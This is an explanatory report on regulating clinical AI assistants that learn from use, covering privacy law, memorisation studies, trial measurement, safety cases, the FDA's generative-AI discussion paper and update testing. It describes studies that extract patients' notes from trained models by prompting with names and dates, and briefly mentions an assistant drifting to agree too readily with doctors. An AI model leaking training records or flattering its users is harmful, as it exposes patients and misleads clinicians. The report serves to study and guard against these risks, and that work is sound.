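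The two main options left are each patient's written authorisation and data without identifiers. Removing identifiers is itself a use of the records, so the supplier needs the hospital's permission in the contract, as HHS's *May a HIO de-identify information and then use it* explains. Once the identifiers are removed, HIPAA no longer restricts what the supplier does with the data. A hospital that wants control over training should therefore look closely at any clause that allows de-identification.

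Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the hospital is normally the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the supplier is a "processor", which follows the hospital's instructions. A supplier that trains a model for its own purposes becomes a controller too. It needs its own legal basis and an exception to the general ban on processing health data, such as explicit consent or scientific research with legal safeguards.

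The GDPR is stricter than HIPAA about what counts as anonymous. If a hospital replaces names with codes, the data remain personal for anyone who can reasonably reverse the coding. Europe's data protection authorities similarly said in a joint opinion in December 2024 that an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data from it is insignificant. Whether the GDPR applies to the model itself can therefore depend on how much it memorises.

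### What removing identifiers achieves

HIPAA recognises two methods of de-identification. Under "Safe Harbor", the hospital or supplier removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, most dates and small geographic areas, and must not know of any way to identify patients from what remains. Under "Expert Determination", a qualified person determines that the risk of identification is very small and documents the analysis. HHS's *De-identification* acknowledges that some risk remains with either method.

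Software can miss identifiers in patient records. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model trained on a different collection of notes that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, where simple dictionary tools found 97%. A hospital therefore needs to test such a tool on its own records.

Patient notes can contain clues to a patient's identity even after every identifier has been removed. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, used a standard tool to remove the identifiers from 222,949 notes from a New York hospital, then trained a small language model to guess six facts about each patient or note. The model got the patient's sex right more than 99.7% of the time and did better than chance even on the month of the note. The researchers then used the guesses to search a database of patients and picked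 one at random from those who matched. At best, they found the right person 0.34% of the time (about 1 in 300), which was 37 times better than guessing the most common value for each fact.

The researchers assumed that the attacker already had a complete database of the hospital's patients, which few outsiders have. An attacker who had to search a whole city would find far more matches and succeed less often. But the researchers also ignored other clues, such as social media posts, and a patient with a rare disease may be much easier to find than average.

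### Models that repeat their training records

A model trained on records can also reproduce them. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to diagnose patients, using 10,000 Yale inpatient records with identifiers left in. The accuracy of its first-choice diagnosis rose from 48.6% to 54.8%, but it also reproduced 3,192 identifiers in 10,000 responses. Most were dates or ages, and 901 were names, some of which may have belonged to doctors. The researchers checked 200 responses by hand and found 98 other sensitive details, such as substance use and family relationships. Most of these would have remained even if the standard identifiers had been removed.

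An attacker can extract text from a patient's record from a model trained on it, without already having part of the record. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 378,035 identifiable notes from family practices. They then gave it only a patient's name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice, which an appointment reminder might contain. In 95.9% of cases, the model's output included text copied from that patient's notes.

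The outputs also revealed diagnoses. They identified patients with an abortion in their record with a score of 0.91 and patients with HIV with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, the scores were about 0.62 and 0.50, so most of the leak came from training. When the researchers supplied only public facts such as age and occupation, the model did no better than chance.

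These figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. Every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis, nobody had removed identifiers, and the model had none of the later training that might teach a chatbot to refuse such requests. Also, 36% of the copied text was harmless template wording.

*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) found much less memorisation in a model about 180 times smaller, which learned from coded events such as diagnoses and prescriptions instead of free text. The researchers gave each of 228,508 patients a random label, A or B, that no medical knowledge could predict. The model recovered the labels at 0.549 on the same scale, barely above chance. Prompts that singled out one patient revealed depression no more often for training patients than for others. But when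 the researchers overtrained a copy on just 1,000 patients, it recovered almost every label. A hospital that repeatedly retrains an assistant on a few thousand of its own notes should worry more about the overtrained copy's result than about the near-chance result.

### Deleting a patient's data

If an assistant has a stored memory, deleting a patient's information is straightforward. The software finds the note that mentions the patient and erases it, along with any copies in backups, logs and summaries.

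Trained weights contain no separate entry for each patient, because training blends all the examples together. The only sure way to remove a patient's record is to go back to a version of the model from before the record was used and repeat the training without it. Unlearning methods need less computation. They train the model further so that it stops producing the unwanted text, but a different prompt may still bring it out. Ordinary updates don't reliably erase old material either. Li and colleagues found that up to 87% of the passages a model had memorised from clinical guidelines remained after a later round of training.

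Suppliers can plan for deletion by keeping each hospital's learned changes in a separate add-on, which they can discard and retrain without touching the main model. They also need to record which patients' data went into each version. This conflicts with another privacy measure, removing patients' names, because the supplier may then not be able to find the edits that came from a patient who wants to withdraw.

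The GDPR gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions that include some research. Withdrawing consent stops future use but doesn't make earlier training unlawful. HIPAA gives patients no general right to have their records deleted. It requires suppliers to return or destroy patient data at the end of a contract if feasible, but doesn't specify whether model weights trained on those data count as patient data.

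### When learning becomes research on patients

US law defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Quality improvement aims to make care better in a particular place. HIPAA treats quality improvement as part of running a hospital, provided generalisable knowledge is not the main purpose. Research on identifiable patients usually needs review by an ethics board and the patients' consent, unless the board waives consent.

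Publication doesn't determine whether a project is research. Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), a law firm, quotes federal guidance that some research is never published and much published work isn't research. The firm says that developing AI arguably counts as research if the developer intends to apply the result widely. Even then, a supplier would need patients' authorisation or a board's waiver to use the records. Its contract with the hospital would also have to allow research, and few such contracts do.

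When a hospital retrains its assistant every month on doctors' past edits to improve its own notes, this looks like quality improvement. The case for calling it research is much stronger if the supplier pools edits from many hospitals to build a product for everyone. The patients' treatment is the same in both cases, because it has already taken place.

If the hospital creates a hold-out set by withholding the assistant's suggestions from one in ten patients, chosen at random, the study is clearly systematic and makes those patients' care depend on chance. The hospital could argue that it only wants to know whether the assistant works on its own wards, but that argument fails if the supplier uses the results to improve the product for other customers. Even if the supplier does not, the argument may fail if the assistant is a medical device, because the FDA's rules on device studies cover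 studies that test a device's safety or effectiveness, whether or not the findings apply elsewhere.

The legal test for whether a project needs a board's approval depends on the project's purpose, so it tracks risk poorly. A harmless study of old notes may need approval while a riskier local experiment does not. A hospital that changes patients' care in order to learn should seek independent review, whatever it calls the project. If it can't install a new assistant on every ward at once, it can choose the order by lot and compare the wards that have the assistant with those still waiting, without taking a useful tool away from anyone.

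### Should patients have to agree?

People tell doctors about abortions, drinking or violence at home to get treatment. They may say less if they expect the conversation to be used to train a product, and Jiang and colleagues stress that good care depends on patients' honesty. Consent matters especially when patient data is used to train a model, because a patient who objects later can't easily have the data removed from the model's weights. The supplier also profits from the data, while the patient may get nothing.

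Opponents of a consent requirement reply that retraining on old edits doesn't change anyone's treatment, and that hospitals have always learned from their records without asking each patient. Consent signed in a waiting room may mean little when nobody can predict what the assistant will do three versions later. If consent is required, the assistant may also become less accurate for the groups that tend to refuse, as with volunteers for a hold-out set.

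Ronaghi and colleagues' study shows how hard it can be to decide whether to require consent. An ethics board waived consent for the use of 26,948 patients' notes. Asking everyone would have been difficult. The patients most afraid of exposure had the strongest reason to want to be asked, but they would probably have refused, which would have weakened a study of that risk.

The arguments against requiring consent are strongest for retraining within one hospital on notes without identifiers, where clear notice and a chance to opt out seem enough. They are weak when identifiable text is used to train a model that other customers will share, and weaker still when a hospital withholds help from patients. US rules let a review board waive consent for some research if the risk is minimal and asking everyone is impracticable. A trial of formatting suggestions could meet that standard, but one that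 withholds sepsis alerts almost certainly couldn't.

### Assistants that help to run trials

Some assistants work on research itself. In *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI*, Lee, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose assistants that screen patients for eligibility, review endpoints (the outcomes by which a trial judges a treatment) and check that staff follow the trial's protocol. The investigator would still make important decisions. Nobody has yet tested the framework, which is meant for Taiwan, and Taiwan's regulator has approved no AI device for such work.

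The effect of an update depends on the assistant's task. If a new version screens participants more strictly, later participants will differ from earlier ones. If it extracts data differently, it may record a blood pressure taken at home instead of one taken in the clinic. In a randomised trial, these changes usually affect both groups alike, but they can still alter the result.

Suppose 2,000 patients with weak hearts join a trial, half on a new drug and half on a placebo. The endpoint is a hospital admission for heart failure, and an assistant classifies each admission from the discharge summary. Version 1 counts an admission only if the summary names heart failure as the cause. Halfway through, the supplier releases version 2, which also counts patients admitted for breathlessness and treated with drugs that remove fluid, even if the summary doesn't mention heart failure. Over the whole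 trial, the placebo group has 100 clear admissions and the drug group has 70. Each group also has 40 borderline admissions, spread evenly over time.

| Version used | Admissions counted, placebo | Admissions counted, drug | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 throughout | 100 | 70 | 30% |
| Version 1, then version 2 | 120 | 90 | 25% |
| Version 2 throughout | 140 | 110 | 21% |

The 25% figure matches neither definition of heart failure. It depends on the date of the update, and an earlier release would have brought it closer to 21%.

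The error is worse without randomisation. Suppose a hospital instead gives everyone the drug from the day of the update and compares admissions before and after. Even if the drug does nothing, the admission rate appears to rise from 10% to 14%, because version 2 counts more admissions.

### Keeping the measurement the same

The simplest remedy is to freeze the whole assistant (model, prompt, memory, reference library and settings) for the duration of the trial. If the model runs on another company's computers, the trial's sponsor also needs a contract that keeps the same version available, possibly for years. The assistant can still learn between trials. Pundi, Bhavnani and colleagues (2025), in *Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank*, recommend using results from completed studies to retrain models.

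Sometimes a freeze is unwise, for example if version 1 turns out to miss dangerous side effects. The sponsor can then run version 2 on all the earlier cases if it kept the original discharge summaries. In the example, this would reclassify 40 borderline admissions from the first half of the trial, 20 in each group. Doctors who don't know which treatment each patient received should check the cases that the two versions classify differently. The sponsor must also choose the definition before seeing results by treatment group, or it will be tempted to pick the version that makes the drug look better.

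Reprocessing works for endpoints because the records still exist, but it can't repair screening errors in the same way. If version 1 wrongly rejected a patient in March and version 2 finds the mistake in September, the patient may already have started another treatment.

Under the good clinical practice guideline ICH E6(R3), the main international standard for running trials, sponsors should validate computerised systems before use and validate later changes in proportion to the risk, considering both existing and new data. ISO 14155:2026 is the equivalent standard for trials of medical devices. US rules on electronic records also require validation and an audit trail, a log of who changed which data and when. If an assistant judges endpoints, that log is of little use unless it also shows which version of the assistant made each judgement.

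FDA guidance from 2023 covers digital tools that collect data from trial participants remotely, such as wearable heart monitors. According to Pundi and colleagues' summary, sponsors must show that a tool is fit for its purpose in the trial, measures accurately and gives consistent results over time. They should also specify minimum technical requirements, such as the model or version. The same standards make sense for assistants that read discharge summaries, although the guidance was not written for them. An assistant that changed itself after every case could hardly meet these standards, since each participant's outcome might come from a different, untested version.

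## What must be shown before first use

Before an assistant advises on real patients, someone has to show that it is safe enough. Aviation, nuclear power and England's health service often do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A test score is only part of that argument. If an assistant suggests the right dose in 98% of test cases, a hospital still needs to know how errors like those in the other 2% would affect patients.

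### How a safety case is built

The safety argument starts with the intended use, because nobody can judge whether a product is safe without knowing who will use it, on which patients and for what purpose. The manufacturer then lists the hazards (possible sources of harm) and adds controls that make each harm less likely or less serious. It gathers evidence that the controls work and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

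ISO 14971, the main international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Manufacturers must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Under the standard, removing a hazard through design takes priority over protective measures such as an automatic block, which take priority over warnings and training. For example, a dosing assistant that cannot open a child's record is safer by design than one that displays "not for children". The standard doesn't fix a level of acceptable risk, so manufacturers set their own criteria. They must also keep collecting information after sale and revise the risk analysis if it proves wrong.

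England's National Health Service (NHS) has two safety standards for health IT systems, described here in their 2018 versions. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the system. Both also cover software that isn't legally a medical device. Each requires a log of hazards and their controls, a written safety case report, and a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in risk management.

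Two safety cases are useful because hazards depend on the setting. A manufacturer can show that its software reads body weight correctly from a records system, but only the hospital knows that its emergency staff enter estimated weights in the same field. Both standards also require someone to reassess the risks when the system is modified, a requirement that is hard to apply to an assistant that changes a little every day.

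### A safety case for a dosing assistant

Suppose an assistant suggests doses of enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner. Doctors usually set the dose in proportion to body weight and reduce it if the kidneys are failing. Too much can cause serious bleeding, and too little can let a clot grow. The assistant reads the patient's weight and latest kidney test from the record, retrieves the hospital's guideline and prompts a language model for a dose. A doctor then decides whether to prescribe it.

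One hazard is a patient's weight entered in the wrong unit. An 80 kg patient weighs 176 pounds, so at 1 mg per kilogram, an assistant that mistakes the pounds for kilograms could suggest 176 mg instead of 80 mg. The manufacturer therefore adds a small conventional program, separate from the language model. It rejects a weight that has more than doubled since the last entry and blocks any dose above the guideline's maximum for the patient's weight and kidney function. Engineers can test a rule of a few lines on almost every combination of values that a hospital will see, whereas nobody can verify a language model by inspecting its parameters.

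If the manufacturer lets the assistant learn from use by using doctors' past edits as examples for the model, some of the safety case no longer holds.

| Claim | Evidence before first use | Once the assistant learns from edits |
|---|---|---|
| Only doctors on adult general wards can open it | Tests of the access settings | Holds |
| It reads the right weight and kidney test | Comparison with 1,000 records | Holds, because learning does not affect this code |
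| Its suggestions follow the guideline in 98% of cases | Test on 2,000 past patients | Lapses with the first stored edit |
| No suggestion exceeds the guideline's maximum | Tests of the separate program | Holds, unless overrides can loosen the limit |
| Doctors catch 80% of the wrong doses that get through | Simulated cases with planted errors | In doubt, because the errors and doctors' habits may change |
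| The remaining risk is acceptable | Calculation from the other claims | Lapses, because two of its inputs are no longer known |

The last claim can easily fail, as in this invented example. An assistant makes 10,000 suggestions a year, of which 200 are wrong. The separate program blocks the 100 that are overdoses, and doctors catch 80 of the rest, so 20 wrong doses reach patients. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many wrong doses doctors prescribe without the assistant.

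Then a group of cautious doctors repeatedly lowers the suggested doses, and the assistant learns to suggest lower ones. Its error rate rises from 2% to 4%, and all the new errors are underdoses. The program still blocks 100 overdoses, but 300 wrong doses now get through. If doctors still catch 80% of them, 60 reach patients. The number of patients who get a wrong dose has tripled, while the error rate has only doubled, because the manufacturer designed the program to block the old errors.

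The claims that still hold are about parts of the system that can't learn. A manufacturer can base more of its argument on such parts, for example by setting a minimum dose as well as a maximum. This loses some of the benefit of learning, because the assistant can no longer follow doctors who have a good reason to depart from the guideline. The manufacturer can also argue that its process for making changes is safe because every update must pass a stated test before it reaches a doctor, but the safety case then depends on how well that test detects unsafe updates.

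### The FDA's discussion paper

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering what evidence to ask for when a device can produce almost any text. It published its ideas in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The document is neither guidance nor policy, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks that the FDA's ideas for testing before sale fit existing procedures, but that some of its ideas for after sale may need new authority.

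Formal policy could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance came years later. The new paper contains 26 questions and drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

#### The risk grid

The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One axis is the function's activity, which has four levels according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). At the lowest level, software gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease. At the second, it gives information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. At the third, it takes action itself under a clinician's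 supervision, and at the fourth, it acts entirely on its own.

The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, ranks high even though the software only gives information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

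The enoxaparin assistant would rank high because it directs an action and could cause severe harm. Softer wording wouldn't lower its rank. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can direct action without words such as "recommend" or "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The FDA also wants to assess whole conversations, since a chat may begin with general information and end with instructions. Learning could cause a similar shift over months. If doctors reward firm answers, an assistant that used to quote a dose range may start to name a single dose, even though its label and intended use stay the same.

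Some functions may rank higher because the user can't check them. The FDA is considering this for tools that patients use and for measurements and laboratory tests. It also asks about tools for generalists working outside their specialty. For software that decides who needs urgent care, the FDA counts both missed urgent cases and unnecessary referrals as errors. Sending everyone to the emergency department is unsafe because it causes unnecessary treatment and takes staff away from sicker patients.

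Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, with the activity axis in place of the probability of harm, because errors are more likely to cause harm when nobody oversees the software. The comparison is only approximate because the grid does not include error rates. An autonomous system that is almost never wrong may harm fewer patients than a poor one that only advises.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for objective criteria and worked examples to clarify the boundaries between categories, but warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of reducing risk. It also objects to treating a tool as riskier just because patients use it. Covington notes that the grid doesn't settle whether a function is a device, what evidence each region would require or how the regions correspond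 to the three existing device classes.

#### The ten benchmark elements

The FDA's approach to testing devices before sale draws on how medicine assesses doctors. A device would first be benchmarked on large numbers of standard tests without patients, then go through "clinical confirmation" in more realistic conditions. The paper lists ten elements for benchmarking, and a manufacturer would use those that suit its product's purpose and risk.

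| Group | Element | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Timely escalation as a case develops, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and to drift in long conversations, without refusing proper requests |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
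| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and patients with special needs |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Useful follow-up questions, and no early fixation on one diagnosis |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation and measurement | Doses by weight and kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clear and considerate wording that does not pressure users or encourage automation bias |
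| Generalisability | Reliability | Consistent results when testers repeat, rephrase or reorder the input |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent or literacy |
| Agentic skills | Carrying out tasks | Safe planning, recognition of tool errors and a human check before irreversible steps |

The manufacturer would test the finished device as doctors will use it, not only the foundation model inside it. A model may give the correct dose of enoxaparin when tested alone, but the device may suggest the wrong one because its software retrieved an old guideline. A conventional program in the device can also block a dose that the model got wrong. An assistant with a memory also needs testing with a full memory, not just the empty one it has at release.

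The manufacturer would also set the methods and pass marks in advance, and experts independent of both the manufacturer and the model's supplier would grade the answers. Another language model could do the grading if it were also independent of both. The FDA recognises that a foundation model may have seen a public test's questions during training, and that a test stops distinguishing between products once they all score near the top. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that one remedy under consideration is for qualified third parties to maintain the test sets and run parts of the assessment.

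The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests that software has a general ability like a person's. It prefers tests of particular tasks that show where a product works, where it fails and what remains uncertain. Many of the ten elements could be tested that way, so the dispute is largely about what a company could claim after passing.

A more basic problem, according to Lenz, is that a pass mark should follow from a requirement the designers set at the start, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write such requirements for a device whose answers vary. For enoxaparin, the designers would have to decide whether to count as correct a suggestion 5% below the guideline dose, or a correct dose with a wrong explanation. Two manufacturers could decide differently and report scores that can't be compared.

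#### The five kinds of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks can't show how an assistant will perform with real records and busy staff. The FDA lists five ways to find out, broadly in order of rigour and of patients' exposure to risk:

- **Retrospective evaluation.** The manufacturer runs the assistant on past patients' data, with some synthetic cases if real ones are scarce.
- **Shadow running.** The assistant works on live cases, but the staff who treat the patients can't see its output.
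- **Standardised patients.** Trained actors present a case to the assistant, as they do in medical schools.
- **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the assistant's output on real cases, sometimes without knowing where it came from.
- **Prospective study.** Researchers plan a study in advance and follow new patients, in some cases assigning them at random to care with or without the assistant.

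The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. In the cheaper alternatives, retrospective evaluation and shadow running, no treating doctor accepts, edits or ignores a suggestion, so the assistant has nothing to learn from. These methods can establish that the first version is good, but not what the assistant will later learn from a hospital's doctors. A prospective study can show some of that, though only for the doctors who take part and only while the study lasts.

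When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the assistant with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The panel is probably the harder standard, because a group can correct its members' mistakes. An assistant that only equals the median clinician is worse than half of clinicians, so it may be advising someone who is better than it is. Digital Health Insights adds that nobody knows how the standard would fit with liability law. The FDA also asks how many cases these comparisons need, which is harder to answer when the errors that matter are rare.

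#### Voluntary files from model suppliers

A manufacturer that builds on another company's model often can't see how the supplier trained or tested it. The FDA asks whether suppliers could give the agency this information in confidence, in a file it calls a Foundation Model Device Master File. With the supplier's permission, manufacturers could then refer to the file in their applications without reading it.

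According to Hall Render, a file could describe the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results on health benchmarks and for different patient groups, and the supplier's commitments about updates. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use.

The commitments about updates would matter most after release, because a description of the model is out of date once the supplier replaces it. But participation would be voluntary, and the FDA itself refers to suppliers' "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks openness could help suppliers win medical customers. That may persuade a small company that specialises in health care, but a supplier with a billion users has much less reason to promise a few device makers that its model will stay unchanged.

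### Less evidence before sale in exchange for more monitoring

The most important question in the paper is whether closer monitoring after an assistant goes on sale could make up for more uncertainty beforehand. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs and watch for drift. The results from before sale would be the baseline for judging later changes, including any the FDA had approved in advance.

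Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, has argued for this exchange since 2024. A study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch. Monitoring covers the patients and hospitals that actually use the device, and it can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Innolitics also says that the cost of studies can bankrupt a company before it reaches the market. Its clients would benefit from the change, but the argument about evidence doesn't depend on that. In a 2025 request for comments, the FDA similarly observed that tests on past or fixed data are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions (Medical Device Network, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*).

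A larger study before sale adds especially little safety when an assistant learns from use, because the version studied may no longer exist a month later.

The main argument against the exchange is that monitoring finds faults only after patients have been exposed to them. Suppose a faulty assistant suggests a dangerous dose once in every 1,000 cases. Hospitals use it 20,000 times a week, and clinicians review a random sample of 200 suggestions each week. The assistant makes about 20 dangerous suggestions a week, but the sample includes one only every five weeks on average, after about 100 have been made. A test on 3,000 similar past patients would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one, with no risk to anybody. Automatic checks could shorten the delay, but only for errors that software can recognise. Data from use can also mislead, as when an alert looks inaccurate because treatment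 prevented the event it predicted.

Lenz doubts that the FDA would make the exchange. Guidance for some devices already allows data collected after sale to settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency's device centre has been reluctant to use that option. If it did, it would also have to make sure the monitoring took place. A hospital that relies on an assistant every day will resist losing it, and so will the company that sells it.

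Companies' responses to the 2025 request are another reason for caution. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, while industry groups opposed universal requirements and asked the FDA to use its existing rules. A company could reasonably oppose a universal rule and still accept monitoring as a condition for its own product. But if the industry secures both less testing before sale and light monitoring afterward, patients will face more uncertainty without the protection meant to offset it.

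The exchange is easiest to defend for tools whose errors are mild, quick to notice and reversible, such as those that give advice about poison ivy. It is much harder to defend for tools that advise on enoxaparin doses or stroke treatment, where one error can kill and a test on old records could have found it before first use. The risk grid could be used to separate the two groups, but the FDA hasn't yet said where the line would fall.

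### Should an assistant be licensed like a doctor?

Some researchers would go further than borrowing the idea of an examination. They would license assistants much as states license doctors. The comparison also suggests an argument for letting assistants learn without a new approval each time:

1. Doctors pass examinations, work under supervision and receive a licence. They then go on learning from practice, and nobody approves each change in how they treat patients.
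2. This arrangement protects patients well enough.
3. An assistant that has passed similar examinations and a period of supervised use is like a licensed doctor in the respects that make the arrangement safe.
4. Therefore the assistant may also go on learning without approval of each change.

The conclusion follows from the premises, though the first premise needs some qualification. Doctors must renew their licences, which a medical board can suspend, and many also renew specialist certificates. But no board reviews what a doctor learns from week to week, so the argument depends mainly on whether the assistant is similar enough to a doctor.

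Published proposals are more cautious than this argument. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) wrote *Software as a Medical Practitioner* in response to a bill in Congress that would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human sign-off. Under their plan, described in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, an assistant would pass national examinations and then a supervised pilot at designated health systems. State medical boards could handle continuing oversight and discipline, with a federal body to keep standards consistent.

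*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, applies the idea to systems that decide on care without a clinician reviewing each case. It starts from the premise, quoted by Hodges (2026), that the United States is running short of doctors just as AI becomes able to do some of their work. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* outlines the steps: examination results at or above the human median, supervised deployment, and a licence for a defined scope of practice.

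Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard argue current device rules are "ill equipped" for generative AI. They want supervised practice, continuous learning and regular assessments. Google sells such models, so it has a stake in the outcome. In 2025, Oscar Freyer and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that rules written for narrow, fixed software are a poor fit for autonomous agents. The FDA cites all three papers in support of its competency approach.

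#### One bad update reaches every site at once

A doctor who learns something wrong about enoxaparin may treat a few hundred patients before a pharmacist or colleague objects. If an update introduces the same error into an assistant used in 200 hospitals, all of them can start making it on the same day. Comparing these hospitals with one another won't reveal the error, because they all use the same assistant.

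Proponents can reply that good updates spread as fast as bad ones, whereas persuading thousands of doctors to drop an outdated dose can take years. The designated health systems in Bressman and colleagues' plan could try each new version before anyone else receives it. That would limit the damage from a bad update, but it amounts to approving the update before general release. An assistant that learns separately in each hospital would not fail everywhere at once, but one hospital's experience would not show that another's version is safe.

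#### Competence can be uneven

An examination tests a small part of what a doctor needs to know. That is enough because human abilities tend to go together, and someone who can explain how failing kidneys affect enoxaparin can almost certainly convert pounds to kilograms. A language model may explain the drug correctly but get the conversion wrong, or answer a question correctly until someone rewords it. Learning from use makes test results even less reliable, because retraining can erase old skills that a doctor would keep.

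The best ways to deal with gaps in testing are to test more widely and to license the assistant for fewer tasks. The FDA's ten elements include unit conversions and reworded questions because models fail on these, and supervised use may expose gaps that no examiner thought of. Bergman and colleagues' defined scope helps even more, since testers can cover the dosing of one drug far more thoroughly than all of medicine. But these measures justify licensing only the version that was tested. If an update can create new gaps, the assistant has to retake at least part of the examination.

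#### An assistant has no professional duty

A doctor owes a duty to each patient and can lose their career by neglecting it. That gives doctors a reason to be careful when nobody is checking, and to admit when a case is beyond them. An AI assistant has no career to lose, so the threat of suspending its licence can't make it more careful, although suspension would stop its use.

One reply is that patients need careful behaviour, whatever produces it, and that testers can measure behaviour. The FDA's elements on scope and uncertainty cover much of what a doctor has a duty to do. Bressman and colleagues would also give medical boards power over the assistant, which would put pressure on the company that sells it. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers also want the FDA to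 hold developers responsible. Such pressure can make a company test more carefully, but it helps less in a case that no tester foresaw, where patients rely on a doctor to notice that something is wrong and stop.

Licensing would also need capable examiners. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called Bressman and colleagues' proposal a "clever thought experiment" that might offer more flexibility than FDA clearance alone. But in their accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, they also questioned whether regulators have the necessary expertise. State boards were set up to judge people, and few have staff who could tell whether a model has lost a skill after retraining.

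The comparison with doctors is a good argument for broad examinations, supervised use and a narrow licence, but not for unchecked learning. The proposals themselves include pilots, regular assessments or continuing oversight. A memory that changes after every conversation can't go through a supervised pilot each time, so the manufacturer would have to test in advance how changes to the memory could affect doses, or prevent them from affecting doses.

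## Testing each update and watching it in service

A manufacturer that tests a change before it reaches doctors still needs a regulator to allow the change. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* discusses the regulator's dilemma, known as the update problem. A regulator can authorise only the version it examined, which denies patients later improvements, or authorise software that keeps adapting, which exposes patients to risks that arise after approval.

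A middle course is to approve the process for making updates instead of each version. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Every update must pass a sound test before it reaches patients.
2. The manufacturer watches each update in service and catches the failures that the test missed.
3. The manufacturer reverses those failures before they do much harm.
4. Therefore the assistant stays safe however often it changes.

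The argument is attractive because it applies whatever the cause of an update. A retrained model, a reworded instruction and a supplier's replacement model must all pass the same test. If doctors' ratings have taught the assistant to agree with them too readily, that version should fail the test too. But a sound test is harder to design than it looks, and the words "however often" are the hardest part of the conclusion to defend.

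### How much worse may a new version be?

No test can prove that two versions perform exactly alike, so a manufacturer has to set a non-inferiority margin, the largest drop in performance it will tolerate. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time and the margin is 2 percentage points. A new version passes if the test shows, with a stated level of confidence, that accuracy has fallen by less than 2 points.

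The new version passes only if the test rules out an unacceptable drop in score. Suppose both versions answer the same 500 cases, the new one scores 1 percentage point lower, and exactly one version is right in 5% of cases. The true change could then be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 1, so the new version fails. With the same result on 3,100 cases, the range narrows to a loss of between 0.2 and 1.8 points, and the new version passes. If a manufacturer stopped at 500 cases and reported "no significant difference", this wouldn't show that the new version was good enough, because the test was too small.

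Drug regulators have long chosen margins by working out two limits and using the narrower, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. One limit preserves part of the standard treatment's benefit, typically at least half, and the other is the smallest loss that matters clinically. If doctors are right 86% of the time without an assistant and 90% with it, preserving half the benefit gives a margin of 2 percentage points. For fatal overdoses, the tolerable loss may be close to zero, so a single margin won't suit every kind of error.

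A margin that is reasonable for one update can still allow too much loss of accuracy over a series. If each update lowers accuracy by 1 point and the manufacturer compares each version only with its predecessor, every update can pass while the losses add up.

| Update | Accuracy | Loss against predecessor | Loss against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | – | – |
| 1 | 89% | 1 point | 1 point |
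| 2 | 88% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 3 | 87% | 1 point | 3 points |
| 10 | 80% | 1 point | 10 points |

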